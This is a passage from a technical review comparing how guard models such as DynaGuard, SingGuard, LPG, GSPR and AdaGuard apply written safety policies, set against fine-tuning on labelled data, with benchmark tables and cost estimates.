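Rewording the policy raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on XSTest by more than 23 points. This is an extreme case, because the model had flagged nearly everything under the original wording. On WildGuard, the new wording made Gemma stricter and changed at least 10 of its 200 verdicts. Its accuracy stayed the same because the number of safe prompts it flagged rose by as much as the number of harmful ones.

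Hu emphasises that the main type of error, false alarms or misses, stayed the same in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. That is a lenient test, since Llama-3.1-8B passes it on XSTest even though its false alarm rate halved. Nobody confirmed that the two instructions meant the same thing, so some of the changes may reflect a difference in meaning. The four dedicated guards in *Safety-Flag* did not receive the reworded instruction.

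Researchers have tested dedicated guards more thoroughly with paraphrased content than with reworded policies. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) paraphrased chatbot responses and scored them with Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian. Of the responses a guard confidently called safe, fewer than 1% had any paraphrase that changed the verdict. Of those it confidently called unsafe, 36% to 75% did, depending on the guard. Several of these higher percentages are round fractions such as 50% and 75%, which suggests that few responses fell into the unsafe group.

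That experiment counts a response as flipped if even one of its paraphrases changes the verdict, so the flip rate rises with the number of paraphrases. This rate can't be compared with those of Weng and colleagues, who count each rewrite separately and subtract noise. The effect of rewording content can be small once a baseline is subtracted. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) reports that rewording instructions in English raised the flip rates of general guards by at most 1.4 points above a placebo. The increases were 3.5 and 1.8 points for ShieldAgent and AgentDoG, two guards built for agents.

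Paraphrasing a policy also affects a dataset's score differently from paraphrasing content. Each content paraphrase changes one item, so many of the effects cancel across a large dataset. A new policy wording changes the prompt for every item and can make the guard stricter or more lenient throughout, as it did with Gemma. Adding test items doesn't reduce this effect, and a confidence interval calculated by resampling items doesn't account for it.

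Weng and colleagues generated the rewrites separately for each trajectory, so their flip rates average over many wordings. An evaluator who pastes one target policy into every prompt depends on a single wording, and these rates don't fully capture the effect of that wording either.

### When could a gain come from phrasing?

If switching between two equivalent wordings of the target policy flips 5% of a guard's verdicts, its accuracy can change by at most 5 points. The switch could therefore explain a 2-point gain over the default policy, but not all of an 8-point gain. This limit is based on the full flip rate, including noise, and covers only the wordings that the evaluator tried.

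Most flips partly cancel, so a gain below the bound may still be real. To find out, the evaluator has to measure how much the score varies between wordings. Suppose accuracy varies from one equivalent wording to the next with a standard deviation $s$, and the evaluator tests $K$ wordings each of the default and target policies. The standard error of the difference between the two averages, counting only the effect of wording, is

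$$SE = s\sqrt{\frac{2}{K}}$$

With $s = 1.5$ points and one wording of each policy, the standard error of the gain is 2.1 points, so a gain of 3 points could easily come from wording. With five wordings of each, the standard error falls to 0.95 points, and the same gain is more than three standard errors from zero. The same calculation works for F1 and AUPRC, although the flip rate doesn't limit how much they can change. It matters most for gains as small as the 0.010 in AUPRC that Llama Guard got from OpenAI's categories, since Inan and colleagues published only one score for that version of the policy.

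The default policy should also be tested in several wordings, because a default wording that happens to score poorly would make any target policy look better. Applying the same changes to both policies, such as putting the exceptions first in each, removes some of the variation from the comparison. The evaluator should report the average and the range over all the wordings instead of the best score.

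## Can training recover what a policy prompt leaves?

Putting the target policy in the prompt gained less than four points in the few before-and-after tests of guard models on general harm, and some guards hardly respond to the policy text. Developers have tried two kinds of training to do better. One is to train a guard on many policies so that it learns to follow whichever policy is in the prompt. The other is to fine-tune a guard on labelled examples from the target dataset so that it learns that dataset's definition of harm.

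If the first kind of training works, the guard can apply a new policy immediately. The second kind needs new labels for every policy, but those labels may contain information that the written policy lacks.

### DynaGuard: thousands of custom rules

Hoover and colleagues trained DynaGuard on business rules as well as harm categories. They wrote about 500 rules by hand and used language models to expand them to 5,000. One rule forbids discussing religion, and another limits returns to orders from the last 60 days. They combined the rules into 40,000 policies and had language models write a conversation for each.

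Long policies are hard for the labelling model too, so GPT-4o checked each conversation against one rule at a time. A conversation that broke any rule counted as a violation. DynaGuard has to reach the same verdict while considering all the rules at once. Human reviewers agreed with 92.6% of the labels in a sample of 743 deliberately difficult examples.

The training has two stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning uses 80,000 examples, half with custom rules and half from WildGuard, BeaverTails, ToxicChat and Aegis 2.0. The researchers turned the labels of these four safety datasets into short policies such as "Do not print harmful content". A third of the training samples include written reasoning before the label.
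2. Reinforcement learning uses 11,000 examples and a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely.

DynaGuard's training data contains none of the rules in DynaBench, the 543-item test set. DynaGuard-8B has an F1 of 73.1 on DynaBench, compared with 60.7 for Qwen3-8B, the model it was fine-tuned from, and 70.1 for GPT-4o-mini. Turning off written reasoning lowers DynaGuard's score only to 72.5.

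On six standard safety benchmarks, average F1 rose from 68.8 to 81.1, just below GuardReasoner-8B's 81.5. But three of the six (Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails and WildGuard) also supplied training data. The average gain was 14.3 points on those three and 10.5 on the other three. Most of the gain on the other three came from SafeRLHF, a dataset from the same research group as BeaverTails. On XSTest the gain was only 2.2 points.

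A smaller experiment separates the two halves of the training data. The table gives F1 for Qwen3-4B after different training.

| Training data | WildGuard | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| Safety datasets only | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| Custom rules only | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| Half of each | 77.2 | 66.7 |
| Half of each, twice as many fine-tuning examples | 74.5 | 71.8 |

The safety datasets barely taught the model to apply unfamiliar rules. The custom rules were more useful for learning about harm: they include no safety taxonomy, yet they raised F1 on WildGuard by 27.0 points. The model trained on safety data, including WildGuard's own, gives a reasonable reference score, so the recovered share is

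$$\frac{68.0-41.0}{79.6-41.0} \approx 70\%$$

This share measures the effect of training, because the untrained model was also given a policy. It may overstate that effect, since 41.0 is a very low starting point. Li and colleagues, the developers of LPG, measured an F1 of 78.9 for untrained Qwen3-4B on WildGuard's test set, using rules based on WildGuard's categories. They counted an item as unsafe if either the prompt or the response was harmful, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. Still, training may have gained part of the 27 points by making up for a poor prompt.

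Written reasoning seems to matter more for transfer than for performance on familiar kinds of rules. When Hoover and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the custom rules with labels only, it scored 75.9 on DynaBench and 53.2 on WildGuard. Adding reasoning examples and reinforcement learning barely changed the DynaBench score (75.4) but raised the WildGuard score to 68.0. The two were added together, so their separate effects are unknown.

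Another test used DynaGuard's explanations to correct a different model, Ministral-8B. The researchers gave DynaGuard the instructions from IFEval, a benchmark of whether models follow explicit instructions, as its policy. They then asked Ministral to rewrite any answer that DynaGuard flagged. Ministral's accuracy rose from 57.3% to 63.8%. It did not improve when three other guards were used in the same way.

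### SingGuard: the same content under edited policies

In DynaGuard's custom-rule data, each policy comes with its own conversation. SingGuard's developers at Ant Group instead show the model the same content under different policies, so that the content alone doesn't determine the label.

*SingGuard* edits a rule by widening it, adding an exemption, or changing the evidence or intent it requires, and then works out the correct label again. For the invented health chatbot, the reply "Take two of these tablets every four hours" becomes safe if the dosing rule exempts over-the-counter medicines. The training data also varies how much of the policy the model sees, from the full taxonomy to a single rule. A language model writes further rules on subjects outside the taxonomy, such as behaviour in sport.

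SingGuard is trained on about 2.5 million text samples and 600,000 multimodal ones, a much larger set than DynaGuard's. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to give a quick verdict, reason through the rules and then give a final verdict. Reinforcement learning rewards only the final verdict and leaves the first token out of the update, so that the model can learn to reverse its quick verdict.

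The policy-change test has 2,000 items, 500 for each of the four possible transitions. The table gives accuracy for SingGuard with full reasoning and for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model.

| Correct label, before → after the policy change | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard |
|---|---|---|
| unsafe → unsafe | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| safe → unsafe | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| unsafe → safe | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| safe → safe | 94.4% | 91.6% |
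| Average | 64.65% | 74.15% |

SingGuard outperformed the general model only on items that are unsafe under the new policy, catching 66.4% of violations compared with 45.2%. It passed slightly less of the permitted content (81.9% compared with 84.1%). The general model was lenient, so some of the improvement may come from SingGuard being stricter rather than applying the rules more accurately.

SingGuard was no better than the general model at allowing content once a policy no longer forbade it. An evaluator needs that ability when the target policy is narrower than the default. OpenAI's 2022 taxonomy, for example, leaves out weapons requests.

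SingGuard scored 70.9% after supervised fine-tuning alone, so reinforcement learning contributed about a third of the gain. Qwen3-32B, a larger general model with no guard training, matched that 70.9% when it wrote out its reasoning.

### LPG and GSPR: naming the violated rule

LPG (Latent Policy Guardrail) is Qwen3-4B fine-tuned on about 40,000 examples. For examples from general safety datasets, Li and colleagues draw a new list of four to ten rules each time and shuffle it. In 30% of cases they add one or two rules from another dataset. The model therefore can't rely on a rule's position or on a familiar list. When content is unsafe, the model must also give the number of the violated rule, as in "unsafe, policy 3".

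Unlike SingGuard's edits, this procedure always leaves the violated rule in the list. As described, it gives the model no examples of harmful content that counts as safe because the relevant rule is missing. The removed-rule test on which DynaGuard did badly did not include LPG, so LPG's flip rate is unknown.

LPG runs ten hidden reasoning steps before its verdict, without writing out its reasoning. Each step takes the model's internal state from the previous step as input, and training pushes these states towards those that full written reasoning would produce. On the altered DynaBench, accuracy was 63.1% for untrained Qwen3-4B, 68.1% for a version trained on LPG's data without hidden steps, and 72.2% for LPG. With 543 items, each score has a standard error of about two points, so it is uncertain how much of the gain comes from the data and how much from the hidden reasoning. LPG's lead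 over DynaGuard-8B on this test is two items.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *GSPR*, also trained guards to name the violated category, which makes a verdict easier to audit. They used 19 taxonomies with 167 policies. Each prompt contains a sample of categories from one taxonomy, and reinforcement learning rewards both the verdict and the category. For Qwen3-8B on four new datasets, category accuracy was 77.9% with the category reward and 72.2% when only verdicts were rewarded. Accuracy on safe-or-unsafe verdicts was slightly lower with the category reward, at 92.1% compared with 93.0%.

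One of the four datasets was OpenAI's 2022 test set. Its taxonomy was not among the 19, so the results on it are direct evidence on whether policy training helps with a new target policy. The table gives F1 scores.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9 | 77.1 |
| Fixed policies in the prompt | 72.2 | 70.6 |
| Varied policies in the prompt | 76.7 | 75.1 |
| GSPR (varied policies, category reward and worked examples) | 74.8 | 75.2 |

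Both models scored about 4.5 points higher when trained with varied policies than with fixed ones, using the same training data and method. Part of that difference may come from the test prompts, because the models trained with fixed policies presumably kept their fixed prompt during testing. For Qwen3-8B, however, all three kinds of training lowered F1, so an evaluator using that model would have done better to supply OpenAI's policy without training.

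Llama Guard 3 had the highest F1 of the guards compared on OpenAI's test set, 80.0, although it named the correct category for only about one text in 1,680. A guard evidently doesn't need to use OpenAI's categories to score well on this test set.

Across the four datasets, GSPR's training raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 92.7% to 93.1%. On one of them, HEx-PHI, the F1 scores are what the accuracies would give if false positives were impossible. That dataset therefore appears to contain only harmful prompts, in which case a guard that flagged everything would score 100% on it.

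### Two guards called AdaGuard

Two teams independently released guards called AdaGuard in 2026. The one by Feng and colleagues judges what AI agents do. They trained it on 10,939 examples that vary both the policy and the agent's behaviour. For instance, two examples might share a policy, but the agent refuses an action in one and carries it out in the other. The reinforcement learning reward gives the guard partial credit for finding some of the violated rules.

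Feng and colleagues tested their guard on 1,000 examples of their own, called AdaptiveSafety, and on DynaBench. The table shows accuracy.

| Model | AdaptiveSafety | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| AdaGuard-0.6B | 82.6% | 51.4% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 58.9% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 83.1% |

AdaGuard-8B beat DynaGuard-8B by 25 points on AdaptiveSafety and lost to it by 3 on DynaBench, so each guard did better on the test set from its own developers. This pattern was clearest in the smallest AdaGuard, which scored 82.6% on AdaptiveSafety but did no better on DynaBench than the 50.8% it would have scored by calling every conversation compliant. It had probably learned patterns in its own dataset rather than a general ability to apply rules.

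The larger model did learn something transferable, since it scored 25 points higher on DynaBench than Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, which belongs to the model family it was trained from. But Qwen3Guard is an easy baseline to beat because its taxonomy is fixed. The paper cautions that the DynaBench result does not establish zero-shot transfer, meaning success on new policies without further training.

The other guard comes from the bank Capital One. Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026), in a paper also titled *AdaGuard*, trained it to decide, for each policy in the prompt, whether to write out reasoning. During reinforcement learning, they compared a verdict reached with reasoning to one reached without it. The model received the largest reward when reasoning corrected a wrong verdict and the largest penalty when reasoning made a correct verdict wrong.

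AdaGuard's test on new policies is unusually well separated from its training data. Its developers set aside 20 categories of input before writing any policies, so no policy written for those categories could enter the training set. AdaGuard scored an F1 of 88.2 on the held-out categories, compared with 86.7 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b at low reasoning effort and 79.6 for DynaGuard-8B. Gemma 4 26B, a general model given only a prompt, scored 88.8. The main comparison omits the smaller Gemma model that AdaGuard is built on, so it doesn't show how much the training helped.

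WildGuard scored 77.5 on the same test even though its standard prompt has no place for a policy. Either many of the held-out policies forbid things that ordinary guards already flag, or violations are so common that a guard earns a high score by flagging heavily. In both cases, a high score is weak evidence that a guard follows the policy it is given.

### Were the test policies really new?

A policy absent from the training data can still resemble policies in it. The table shows how new the policies in the main tests were.

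| Guard | Test and measure | Baseline → trained guard | How new were the policies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B | DynaBench, F1 | 60.7 → 73.1 | New rules from the team that wrote the training rules |
| SingGuard | Its policy-change test, accuracy | 64.65 → 74.15 | New rules, generated in a similar way |
| LPG | GuardSet-X, accuracy | 75.6 → 96.9 | Probably familiar, since training used the same collection |
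| LPG | WildGuard, F1 | 78.9 → 84.1 | New taxonomy, familiar harms |
| LPG | PolicyGuardBench, F1 | 53.5 → 77.9 | Rules for web agents |
| GSPR (Qwen3-8B) | OpenAI's test set, F1 | 77.1 → 75.2 | New taxonomy, familiar harms |
| AdaGuard-8B, Feng and colleagues | DynaBench, accuracy | 51.9 → 76.8 | Another team's rules |
| AdaGuard, Rad and colleagues | Held-out categories, F1 | No baseline → 88.2 | Categories excluded from training |

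For LPG's training data, Li and colleagues rewrote each category of BeaverTails, Aegis 2.0 and ToxicChat as a one-sentence rule, such as a ban on instructions for acquiring illegal drugs. If an evaluator gave LPG ToxicChat's definition and tested it on ToxicChat, a good score would not show that it can apply a new policy, because it had already trained on that dataset's labels and a version of its policy. The same is true of DynaGuard, which trained on those three datasets and WildGuard.

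GSPR was not trained on OpenAI's taxonomy, but the taxonomy's main subjects, including hate, violence and self-harm, appear under similar names in the taxonomies it was trained on. Cases where a new policy contradicts the training policies are harder, for example when it permits something they all forbid. Li and colleagues' rule lists for WildGuard and HarmBench contain no such cases, because they always include the violated category when an item is unsafe.

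Tests on another team's unusual rules are more convincing. LPG gained 24 points over Qwen3-4B on PolicyGuardBench, which covers policy violations by AI agents that use websites. DynaGuard-4B, which also hadn't trained on that benchmark, scored almost the same as LPG (77.0). Both were well behind GPT-4o, which scored 87.8 with a prompt alone. GPT-5.2 also beat DynaGuard and AdaGuard on DynaBench. So training on many policies can make a small model much better at following unfamiliar rules, but on these two tests the trained models scored below stronger general models that were only given the policy in a prompt.

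### Fine-tuning on the target dataset

The original Llama Guard paper gives an idea of how many labeled examples a guard needs from the target dataset. Inan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard and its base model, Llama 2 7B, on ToxicChat. Llama Guard needed only 20% of the training data to match Llama 2 trained on all of it. If the training portion is about half of ToxicChat's 10,166 inputs, 20% is roughly 1,000 inputs, and about 70 of those would be toxic.

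Earlier guard training, even on a different policy, evidently made the new definition easier to learn. But this experiment compares two starting points for fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much better fine-tuning works than putting the policy in the prompt.

The experiment with Qwen3-4B comes closer to answering this question. The model trained on four safety datasets, including WildGuard's own labels, scored 79.6 on WildGuard, compared with 68.0 for the model trained only on custom rules, a difference of 11.6 points. Adding 40,000 custom-rule examples to 40,000 safety examples lowered the WildGuard score to 74.5.

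LPG's results suggest a similar advantage. Training raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 21 points on GuardSet-X, where the 7,491 training examples came from the same collection as the test. Accuracy rose only 9 points on the altered DynaBench, despite 13,500 training examples from DynaBench, because the test rules differed from the training rules. Part of the gap is probably due to difficulty, since each GuardSet-X item has one relevant rule while DynaBench uses long lists of rules.

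In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that classifies content directly from a written policy. The company said at the time that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled samples could still outperform the model.

If a policy has no labelled dataset, a developer can generate training examples. BARRED (April 2026) trains a guard for a single policy on synthetic data. This reduces annotation work, but labels derived from the policy text can't show how human annotators decided cases the text leaves open.

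### What labels convey that the policy leaves out

Labels show how strictly annotators applied the policy. "Content that may annoy someone" could cover a mild joke or only a sustained attack, and a few dozen labelled examples can narrow this down. Much of the benefit of fine-tuning may come from learning this threshold. When Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard on Aegis labels, F1 rose far more than AUPRC, which fits this explanation.

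Labels also reflect decisions that were never written into the policy. ToxicChat's annotators, for example, settled some questions in discussion, and the labels are the only public record of much of what they decided. Fine-tuning can teach a guard model an unwritten convention if it appears often enough in the labels, even if nobody can state it.

Fine-tuning on a dataset's labels also teaches a guard the annotators' consistent mistakes. Suppose a guard that follows the written policy perfectly disagrees with 100 of a dataset's 1,000 labels. The annotators followed an unwritten convention in 60 of those cases and made random errors in the other 40. The policy-following guard scores 90%. A guard that learned the convention from labels could reach 96%, but could not predict the random errors. The extra 6 points are an improvement only if the convention reflects what the dataset's creators meant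 by harm. If the convention came from a filter such as Perspective API, the fine-tuned guard has learned to imitate that filter.

A fine-tuned guard has seen more texts like those in the test than a prompted guard has, so the difference in their accuracy reflects both that exposure and the gap between the labels and the written policy.

### Data, cost and speed

The choice between these approaches depends on how many items the guard has to judge and how often its policy changes.

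| | Policy in the prompt, no new training | Guard trained on many policies | Guard fine-tuned on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target labels needed | Only for testing | Only for testing | Perhaps a thousand to tens of thousands, plus a test set |
| Text to process per item | Policy and content | Policy and content | Content alone, if the developer removes the policy |
| After a policy change | Edit the text and test again | Edit the text and test again | Relabel affected examples, retrain and test again |

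The policy can be much longer than the message being checked. With a 600-token policy and a 50-token message, the guard reads 650 tokens per item, while a fine-tuned guard that doesn't need the policy reads only 50. Storing the processed policy and reusing it for each message can remove much of this extra work.

Writing out reasoning usually takes a guard more time than reading the policy. Three of the papers each timed the same guard, or close variants of it, with different amounts of reasoning. Hardware and inputs differ between papers, so only times within the same row are comparable.

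| Guard and measure | No reasoning | Selective or hidden reasoning | Full written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SingGuard, accuracy on policy changes | 72.0% in 0.43 s | 73.8% in 0.67 s | 74.2% in 7.28 s |
| LPG, accuracy on altered DynaBench | 68.1% | 72.2% in 0.87 s | 73.1% in about 4.2 s |
| AdaGuard (Rad and colleagues), F1 on held-out categories | 86.6 in 2.64 s | 88.2 in 7.45 s | 88.2 in 11.55 s |

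SingGuard's selective mode stops after the first verdict if the model is confident, and otherwise continues with written reasoning. It achieves most of the gain from full reasoning in less than a tenth of the time. More reasoning doesn't always help. Rad and colleagues found that raising gpt-oss-safeguard-20b from low to high reasoning effort increased its average time from 8 to 63 seconds and lowered its F1 on the held-out categories from 86.7 to 77.7.

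Whether labels save money overall depends on which SingGuard mode the fine-tuned guard replaces. At 50 cents each, 5,000 labels would cost $2,500. If a GPU costs $2 an hour and handles one item at a time, a fine-tuned guard as fast as SingGuard's quick mode would save 6.85 seconds per item over full reasoning, or about 0.4 cents, and would recover the cost of the labels after roughly 660,000 items. Compared with the selective mode, it would save only 0.24 seconds per item and break even after nearly 19 million items. Servers normally process many items at once, which would raise both break-even points.

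Guards that take their policy from the prompt adapt more easily when the policy changes, because a fine-tuned guard keeps applying the old definition until someone retrains it. For retraining, annotators may need to review only the affected categories if the labels record them. For example, removing a weapons rule means rechecking the items labelled unsafe for weapons, since some may still break another rule. Adding a rule takes more work because any item previously labelled safe might violate it.

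If a guard model reads a written policy, the developer can edit that policy in minutes but still has to check that the verdicts change. Even after extensive training on edited policies, SingGuard flagged more than a quarter of the items that a policy change had made safe.
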